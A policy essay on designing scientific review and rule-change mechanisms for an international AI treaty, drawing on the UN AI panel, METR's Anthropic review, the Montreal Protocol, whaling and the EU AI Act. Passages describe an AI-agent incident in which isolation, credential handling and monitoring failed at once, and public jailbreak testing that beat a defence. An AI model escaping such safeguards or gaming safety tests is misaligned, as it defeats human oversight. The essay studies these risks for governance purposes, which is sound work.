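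Reviewers may resist giving numerical estimates. The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. That may be honest, but governments that receive no estimate will have to use their own. Reviewers can more easily answer a narrower question, such as whether any model trained below the current compute cap can do one of the dangerous things the treaty lists.

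The question also has to specify the measure. The second edition of the Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), said AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was about 12 hours. The newer model explains some of the gap, but the two figures also use different standards. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that METR's figure is the length of task a model completes half the time, which is well short of reliable completion. If a treaty set a threshold of one hour without naming a success rate, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

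Leaving military AI or the harm done by the restriction out of the review would be especially damaging. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military AI, and a treaty review with the same limit could not follow a project that a government moved into its defence ministry. If reviewers examined only the technology's dangers, they could never find that the restriction was too strict.

### Who appoints the reviewers

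The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how governments argued over the panel's independence from the start. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel.

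Governments may ignore findings they had no part in, particularly if most of the experts come from countries with different interests. But if governments can shape the findings, reviewers may soften unwelcome ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to address both risks. Governments help set its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the assessment. This makes the process slow, with each cycle taking six to seven years. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more political.

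That delay would be too long for an AI treaty, and requiring governments to approve the text would let the state with the most to lose hold it up. It would be better for governments to choose the questions and the reviewers at the beginning and respond to the findings at the end. The UN panel is close to this arrangement because nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings, but governments have little control over which topics it covers.

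The principle of independence from industry was less controversial, but it is harder to put into practice. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Barring such people would exclude valuable expertise, because private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 and employ many of the people who understand those models best. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't say when they must step aside. A treaty should at least bar reviewers from working on findings about their own employers.

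The panel also depends on governments for its survival. All 40 members' terms end in February 2029, and the Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel continues. Governments, companies and foundations support it through voluntary contributions, which the resolution requires to be public. Staggered terms and fixed funding would make it harder to punish reviewers for an unwelcome finding.

### What the reviewers can demand to see

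Neither AI body can make a company hand over anything. Government experts have little more access, since the United Nations panel found that they mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

The best recent example of what access can achieve is a voluntary review. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and credit to run their models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

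This access revealed a more precise estimate than Anthropic had published. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it hid how close the company was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

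The public could not check much of this. Under the agreement described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

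Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give others a roadmap. This argument has some merit, because publishing a review that showed every laboratory how to go faster would add to the danger under review. It justifies withholding the details from competitors, and therefore from the public, but not from treaty reviewers. The company also should not decide alone what counts as a secret, since it could use that power to hide an embarrassing result.

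A treaty could let reviewers see everything, on the company's premises if necessary, and have a second team with the same access repeat the most important calculations. Someone outside the company would rule on each redaction. In the published version, reviewers would state which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, a right that Anthropic granted with little disadvantage to itself. Finding reviewers would be harder, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models and neither government would welcome the other's experts. Both might accept reviewers from third countries, but most countries lack people who can assess frontier systems.

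A company can also end voluntary access whenever it regrets granting it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR wide access again that summer, but a treaty should not rely on every company reacting that way.

### How much evidence is enough

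Even with full access, reviewers may find evidence of danger that falls well short of proof. Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should need before they act.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring too high a standard of evidence for regulation makes governments systematically neglect certain risks, because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of harms that have never happened. They add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. They conclude that regulation should first aim to make risks easier to identify and study, and set out 15 goals for doing so.

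In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should rest on scientific understanding of AI and also speed up the production of evidence, for example through testing before release, greater disclosure by companies and protection for outside researchers. Rules based on guesses can target the wrong danger, and if the guesses are publicly proven wrong, governments may find it harder to win support for the next rule.

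The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both recommend rules that produce evidence. A treaty that required incident reports and outside testing would suit both. They still disagree on how much governments may restrict before that evidence arrives.

The worked example shows how long it takes to meet a high standard. With an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, each failed test multiplies the odds of danger by eight. Suppose each test takes a year and AI capabilities double every four months.

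| Failed tests in a row | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Doublings of capability meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 14% | 3 |
| 2 | 57% | 6 |
| 3 | 91% | 9 |

Reviewers who had to be 90% sure would need three years, and a dangerous technology would fail all three tests only about half the time. Yet untested deployment was no longer worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeded about 1%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all three share a flaw, the second and third add much less than the table suggests.

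The treaty should match the standard of evidence to the harm a wrong decision would cause. A plausible mechanism for serious harm should be enough to require a developer to run tests or open its records, because a mistaken demand does little harm. Stopping a product for a year should take stronger evidence, perhaps one failed test of known accuracy. A permanent ban should take stronger evidence still, unless the product's benefit is trivial. The treaty should set these standards beforehand, because during a dispute each side will choose the one that gives the answer it wants. Reviewers should also have to state how confident they are, because "insufficient evidence" could describe a 0.1% chance of catastrophe or a 40% one.

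### Whether the reviewers advise or decide

Both AI bodies only advise, and the meetings they advise have little power to act. The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The UN states that the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The panel's co-chairs may also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but no government has to reply.

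A treaty can give the reviewers the final word on narrow questions of fact, such as whether a model crossed a threshold or whether a test was valid. Governments would then decide how to respond, and would have to publish their reasons within a fixed period if they did nothing. The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels also advise, but they report to parties that can change the limits. Letting the reviewers decide the response would be faster, but governments would fight much harder over appointments, and how much risk to accept is a political question that expertise in machine learning does not settle.

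### How often they report

The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the technology changes. The United Nations report cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. METR's estimates of this length doubled about 7.5 times in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months.

If reviews are *T* months apart and capability doubles every *d* months, capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* between reviews.

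| Interval between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 12 doublings, 4,096-fold | 6.9 doublings, about 116-fold |
| 1 year | 3 doublings, 8-fold | 1.7 doublings, about 3.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.5 doublings, about 2.8-fold | 0.9 doublings, about 1.8-fold |
| 2 months | 0.5 doublings, about 1.4-fold | 0.3 doublings, about 1.2-fold |

At the faster rate, if models could do one-hour tasks at one review, they would be able to do eight-hour tasks a year later. After four years, they would be able to do tasks that take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

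A doubling time of four months is probably the safer planning assumption, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Naam reads the evidence differently, noting that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart. Even with a seven-month doubling time, a yearly review would be too slow, since capability would more than triple between reports.

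The doubling time is more reliable than the estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so a yearly review would still span about three doublings. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the estimate for any one model by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is about 1.2 doublings, so a model could cross a threshold nearly five months before or after the official estimate. Fithian found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The number of doublings is therefore a poor measure of how much danger has grown, though it is a fair guide to how out of date a review is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving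 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's latest results, adds that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

#### Interim updates

The Safety Report ran into this problem within a year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that the field was moving too fast for one annual report, so they added shorter updates. The first, published on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, according to *First key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The second, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management.

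The updates shortened governments' longest wait for news on capabilities from about a year, the gap between editions, to about eight and a half months. At the faster rate, that is a reduction from three doublings to two. An update halfway between the editions would have cut that wait to about six months. Updates are quicker partly because each covers only part of the subject, so a government that reads one may miss how a new capability affects safeguards that the reviewers last examined months earlier.

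The age of the evidence matters more than the gap between publications. The UN panel's benchmark data ran to about May 2026, two months before its preliminary report. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, says the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. By then the preliminary report's data will be about a year old, although only ten months will separate the two reports.

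#### Trigger reviews

A trigger review starts with an event, such as an accident or a surprising test result. The UN panel's September brief was in practice a trigger review, although no rule required it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, and the panel published its brief about two months later, on 21 September. Governments would have waited about ten months for the next annual report. At the faster doubling rate, the brief cut the wait from about 2.5 doublings to half of one.

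The panel's brief drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response had all failed at once. The panel also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for an international reviewer.

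To publish quickly, the panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version, and its briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Much of the evidence came from the companies involved. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) also drew broad conclusions from one dramatic case, including that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". These conclusions may be right, but a single incident cannot show how common such failures are. A treaty could label rapid findings as provisional and require the next full review to confirm, correct or withdraw each one.

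The choice of triggers can also bias the evidence. If only accidents start a review, reviewers will see the technology mostly at its worst, and they will miss incidents that nobody discloses. The triggers should therefore include capability results, sharp falls in the cost of a dangerous ability, and good news, such as a new method that makes testing much more reliable. According to dpa-AFX, the UN Secretary-General noted a call in September for an institution that could convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Such a body would have to be selective, because 40 part-time experts reviewing every alarm would soon have no time for the annual report.

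### Signs of a failing review

- The reviewers call for more research on the same question in report after report, and nobody funds or orders that research.
- By the time governments meet, the newest data are more than two doublings old.
- Companies choose what the reviewers see, or readers cannot tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.
- The public version sounds more reassuring than the confidential one.
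- Reviewers never disagree with a company's account of its own safety. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report was a healthy sign.
- Several reviews reach the same conclusion, but they share authors or cite one another.
- Urgent findings stay provisional for years because no full review returns to them.
- Governments rewrite the findings before publication, or leave them alone and never reply.
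- Funding or reappointment comes into question soon after an unwelcome result.

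## Tying the review to changes in the rules

Reviewers may find that a limit is too loose or too strict, but the limit stays the same until governments change it or a treaty clause changes it automatically. A finding can lead to a new rule by five main routes, which differ most in who can block a change and what happens if nobody acts.

### Five routes from a finding to a rule

| Route | How the rule changes | Who can block the change | What happens if nobody acts |
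|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | The parties vote, and the result binds all of them | A minority large enough to defeat the vote | The old limit stays |
| Amendment | The parties agree on new text and then ratify it | Each state for itself, and enough refusals keep the text out of force | The old text stays |
| Expiry unless renewed | The rule ends on a set date | Only a majority large enough to renew the rule | The rule lapses |
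| Automatic change | The rule changes once the facts meet a stated condition | Whoever certifies that the facts meet it | The old rule stays until someone certifies |
| Withdrawal | One state gives notice and leaves | Usually nobody, though other states may dispute it | The state remains bound |

The last column can affect whether a rule survives, even when the parties' views and the voting rule stay the same. Suppose that a treaty has ten parties, any decision takes eight votes, and seven parties want to keep a cap. An open-ended cap would stay, because the other three cannot get eight votes to lift it. A cap that expires unless renewed would lapse, because the seven are one vote short of renewing it.

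An expiry date pushes governments to decide, but they may do so late or not at all. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments completed the extension only two days before the treaty would have ended in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

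If a rule changes automatically, it doesn't need a last-minute vote. Proposals for AI usually do this with a relaxation condition, which is set in advance and loosens a restriction once it is met. There is little precedent for this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that specified the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with states that wanted to leave early.

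Early withdrawal can end a whole treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and under the treaty's terms that notice ended the agreement for everyone two years later. States may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise its exit.

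Even without a withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties always allows the parties to end an agreement by unanimous consent, and a state may argue that circumstances have changed so fundamentally that the agreement no longer binds it. For an AI treaty, Finke suggests that one such change could be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have.

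### How governments tightened the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, probably has the best record of turning scheduled reviews into new rules. Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to assess the treaty's limits on these substances at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts on the science, the environment, the technology and the economics, which have a year to report.

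On the basis of these assessments, the parties can adjust the limits under Article 2, paragraph 9. The secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the adjustment passes if it wins all three of these majorities:

- two thirds of all the parties voting
- more than half of the developing countries voting
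- more than half of the other countries voting

The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies governments.

The separate majorities give each group of countries a veto. Suppose that 110 developing countries and 40 others vote. If 20 of the 40 vote against a proposal, it fails, even if the other 130 governments support it. Under the original treaty, the supporters of an adjustment had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest users could block any change. The London Amendment of 1990, in the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that test with the two group majorities. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

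#### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

The treaty's first main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* gives the successive deadlines for developed countries.

| Agreed in | Cut in CFCs, compared with 1986 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% | 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 100% | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% | 1996 |

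In just over five years, governments went from promising to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 to promising to end it by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The 1987 agreement also had a useful default. Under the original text in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the 50% cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted to stop the cut needed that majority, so a deadlock would have left it in place.

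The parties made the later CFC cuts by adjustment and added new chemicals by amendment. According to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they based the London cuts on the assessments that Article 6 requires. They used both routes at four meetings between 1990 and 1999, and the table compares the speed of the two routes at the first three meetings.

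| Meeting | Time until the adjustments took effect | Time until the amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |

Even these figures make the amendments look better than they were. Each amendment took effect once 20 parties had ratified it, as the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) shows for the Montreal meeting, and then bound only the parties that had ratified it. UNEP's *Decision IX/10* notes that many parties had still not ratified the London Amendment in September 1997, more than seven years after its adoption. By contrast, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

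#### Exemptions for essential uses

Since 1996 the limit on CFCs for developed countries has been zero, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. In 1992 they decided that an essential use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and must have no feasible alternative. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, and the parties reduced it as companies developed inhalers without CFCs.

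There is no exemption unless the parties grant one, so whoever wants one has to make the case for it. This made a total ban easier to accept, because governments did not have to prove beforehand that they could replace every use.

Parties can also loosen limits by adjustment, but they have rarely done so. In 2018 they agreed to allow small amounts of some less harmful CFC substitutes for a few more years, for uses such as servicing old fire-protection equipment and treating burns.

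#### Why it worked

Adjustments were only part of the reason for the treaty's success. Refrigerator makers did not need CFCs in particular, and chemical companies could sell them substitutes. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop. Some producers expected to profit from the substitutes.

Governments could also measure what they were controlling. The treaty gives each chemical a number for its power to destroy ozone. CFC-11 counts as 1 and CFC-115 as 0.6, so 100 tonnes of CFC-115 use up as much of a country's allowance as 60 tonnes of CFC-11. Scientists can check whether the controls are working by measuring these chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China,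 and emissions soon fell again.

The treaty also discouraged countries from staying out and helped developing countries afford to join. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* points to the treaty's restrictions on trade in CFCs with countries outside it, the extra time for developing countries and the fund that helped them switch. Article 10 requires the fund to cover all of these countries' agreed extra costs of compliance.

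#### What does not carry over to AI

The trade restrictions could carry over to AI, since treaty members could refuse to sell advanced chips to other countries. The concentration of producers carries over in part. Few companies train the most capable models, but a given level of ability takes less compute every year, so more companies will be able to reach it.

The other advantages are mostly missing for advanced AI. No substitute offers its benefits without its dangers, and no instrument measures the danger the way a monitor measures ozone.

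Adjustment may also be too slow. If a panel takes a year to report and governments wait for the report before proposing a change, the new limit takes effect about two years after the panel began work. If capability doubles every four months, the faster rate used earlier, it doubles six times in those two years, a 64-fold increase.

The direction of change also differs, since ozone negotiators began with a mild limit and tightened it as the evidence grew, while a precautionary treaty may begin with a strict limit that governments mean to loosen. Under the same voting rule, a minority that distrusts the evidence could then keep the strict limit in place indefinitely.

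### The whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling shows how this can happen. The International Whaling Commission needs three quarters of the votes cast to change catch limits. In 1982 it adopted the moratorium by 25 votes to 7, one more than needed, with 5 abstentions. Lifting it requires the same majority, so if 32 governments voted, any nine could keep it in place.

Like the ozone treaty, the whaling moratorium included a commitment to review. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The commission was to keep this under review "based upon the best scientific advice", assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, and then consider setting other limits. The text did not specify what finding would justify other limits, or what would happen if the members could not agree.

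In July 1990, the deadline year, members of the International Whaling Commission changed the dates in the catch-limit tables to cover the next season (IWC, *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments*, 1990), but the commercial limits stayed at zero.

Meanwhile, its scientists were designing a new way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It uses whale surveys and records of past catches, and sets a lower limit when the estimates are less certain. Whalers therefore have a reason to support better surveys. In 1992 a compromise resolution kept the moratorium while this work continued. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), only Norway, which wanted the moratorium to end at once, voted against the resolution, and eleven members abstained. In 1993 the chair of the scientific committee resigned because the commission had not acted on the committee's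 advice.

The members accepted the procedure in 1994 but did not use it, because they first wanted an inspection scheme to make sure that whalers kept to the limits. *Whales for missiles*, published by the animal protection newspaper Animal People, quotes a 1993 conversation in which Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, told US Vice President Al Gore that Norway would help design the scheme only if nobody could then use "legal loopholes" to retain the moratorium. Gore promised to negotiate in good faith. The talks on the scheme reached an impasse in 2006. An International Whaling Commission annual report from 1998 describes the commercial limits as unchanged since 1982, and they remain unchanged.

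In September 2018 the members voted 41 to 27 to reject a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. They also declared that the commission's purpose was to conserve whales. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and did so in 2019.

#### Precaution upheld or a broken promise

Supporters of the moratorium can argue that the commission was right to insist on inspection. Whalers had driven one species after another close to extinction while the commission was setting their quotas. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them. A formula that relies on catch records gives the wrong limit if the records are false. On this view, the members upheld precaution when they refused to relax the rule before they could enforce its replacement.

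Whaling countries can reply that the commission promised a scientific review, received the method it had asked for, and then kept adding requirements. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* attributes the 1982 vote to scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Better surveys could reduce the uncertainty, but some members would have opposed commercial whaling whatever the scientists found, because they thought killing whales was wrong.

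Each reading is partly right. The members kept to the wording, which committed them only to an assessment and to considering other limits. But the text mentioned only scientific advice, so a government could reasonably expect that advice to settle the matter. The moratorium has protected whales well, since commercial catches are a small fraction of what they were in the 1960s. It has also led the commission to lose control over most of the whaling that continues. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection to the ban, and Japan now sets its own limits.

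A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating which finding would loosen the rule, who decides whether the evidence supports it, and what happens if there is no decision by the deadline. If some governments object to the activity on moral grounds, they should say so and negotiate a permanent ban.

The International Whaling Commission did set an expiry date for a separate ban, which covered the Indian Ocean. Its *Amendments to the Schedule* (1989) extended that ban until 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise", and in 1992 the members made it indefinite. The expiry date meant that supporters of the ban had to win a vote to keep it, though it did not guarantee that whaling would resume.

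### Reviews that need everyone's agreement

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has regular reviews but no quick way to act on them. Its parties hold a review conference about every five years, where they also consider new science. They customarily decide by consensus, so one government can block a conclusion.

Several parties to the treaty have accused one another of violations, but it still has no inspectors to settle the accusations. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement after more than six years of negotiations, and that year's review conference broke up without a result and resumed a year later.

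Deadlock over the ban on germ weapons does less damage than it would in a treaty on AI, because the ban stays in force and nobody loses much by giving up the weapons. But the parties can't easily strengthen the ban, even when the science of biology changes. If a treaty covers a technology with large benefits, a consensus rule could also block those benefits for decades.

### How an AI agreement could end

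Finke's study is one of the few on how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke assumes the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, while a few less advanced countries stay outside the agreement. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met conditions for relaxing it, and a high enough cap would effectively end the agreement.

Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

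- **Accuracy.** The condition should be met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** Governments should keep a plausible way out if they change their minds.
- **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the world meets the condition.
- **Precedent.** A similar condition should have worked in an earlier treaty.

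Finke suggests this order of importance, assuming the parties consider AI about as dangerous as governments considered nuclear war in the 1960s. The table gives the ratings.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving the agreement | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that allow a state to withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
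| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI, for example by withstanding cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could judge it, though governments might weigh the risks differently. The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether researchers can explain a model's outputs in terms of the concepts it uses internally.

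The rating for incidents seems too high. As Finke acknowledges, a year without accidents under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one. Counting accidents is also less objective than its high verifiability rating implies, because people may disagree about whether the AI or its user caused the harm.

#### The proposal

Finke combines several of these conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the rules. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

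The plan resembles the path from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, except that Finke would impose the restriction at once and postpone only the conditions for loosening it. That order makes more sense for a technology that develops this fast. The parties would also learn how safety research progresses under a cap before deciding how much of it to require.

#### Gaming the conditions

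Companies that want the cap lifted have a reason to satisfy the wording of a condition without making AI much safer. An experiment that Finke describes shows how easily a condition could mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition had been that no tester succeeded on all ten questions in 3,000 hours of testing, the parties would have raised the cap just before the defence failed.

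Someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cheat, by causing incidents on purpose. Finke cites a database that attributed 211 of 370 AI incidents in 2025 to malicious actors. Those people presumably had other motives, but the figure suggests that causing an incident is not difficult.

Reviewers could make the review harder to game by combining several measures, keeping some tests secret, and opening others to the public. The parties should also be able to lower the cap again if a safeguard fails. Companies would still keep the models they had already trained, so the first increases should be small.

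#### Pressure at the deadline

If the date is fixed, companies know when to be ready. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and that the renewal decision would attract lobbying.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and by its final day companies have bought enough chips to train with 10²⁷. If the treaty lapses, the largest training run can grow 100-fold at once. If the cap instead triples every six months, it passes 10²⁷ only at the fifth increase, two years after the first. Reviewers would have time to examine each new generation of models and could stop the increases if they found a problem.

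Five years is also a long time for a fixed cap. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a training run at the cap after five years will achieve what originally took 243 times as much compute. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap but includes no procedure for lowering it. The treaty would need one, and an adjustment that binds all parties would work better than an amendment.

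#### Deadlock

The proposal is weakest when the parties cannot agree. Both the relaxation conditions and the two-year extension need their consent. If they agree on neither, the agreement presumably ends after five years, so a government that wants no limits can reject every draft and wait for it to expire. In the whaling commission, deadlock instead favored the supporters of the ban.

Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because an organisation acting alone might make them too strict or too lax. A named group of states could approve them instead, which would remove the other states' vetoes but not those of the group's members.

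The automatic cut in the original Montreal Protocol suggests another remedy. The organisation's draft conditions could take effect unless two thirds of the parties rejected them, and the cap would remain until someone met those conditions. A state that found the conditions intolerable could still withdraw. Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty that gave the organisation this much power, so drafters might have to limit the conditions it could set.

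Finke set the notice period for withdrawal at four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a large AI data centre, and the parties may need to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that is building one. But this gives the other parties only four months' warning. A government could build its data centre first and give notice when it was ready to train, unless the treaty made it declare new construction. The fastest planned data centre of the largest kind would take 12 months to build, so a longer notice period might be safe if inspectors could monitor chips in countries outside the treaty.

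### When rules change outside the review

Governments may also change the rules for reasons largely unrelated to the review, as the EU did with its AI Act in 2026. Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate parts of the Act by August 2028, the whole Act by August 2029 and its enforcement by August 2031.

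The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices change by different routes, rather like the ozone treaty's adjustments and amendments. The Commission can add a high-risk use itself, and the addition takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Adding a banned practice requires new legislation.

The Commission adopted its first yearly report in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on 3,791 incidents, the latest almost a year old, and 547 responses to a public consultation. The Commission mainly concluded that it was too early to judge, partly because the high-risk rules did not apply yet. It also identified one possible gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual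 images of real people without their consent.

By then the EU had decided on bigger changes. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported the proposal to postpone the high-risk rules in November 2025, before the Commission produced any report under Article 112. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, 13 days before the Commission adopted its report, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

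The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the law as part of a wider drive by EU leaders to simplify legislation. These reasons are understandable, but none is a finding that high-risk AI was safer than lawmakers had thought.

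The same law banned the sexual deepfake systems from 2 December 2026, and its preamble refers to the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review. Here the new rule was consistent with the review, but the timing suggests that public concern about "nudification" apps did more to produce the ban than the report did.

The Commission had first proposed that the postponed rules apply automatically to stand-alone high-risk systems six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The final law kept only the date. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same pressure to postpone.

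The delay will have some lasting effects. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Each extra month of delay therefore adds products that may never have to meet the requirements. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

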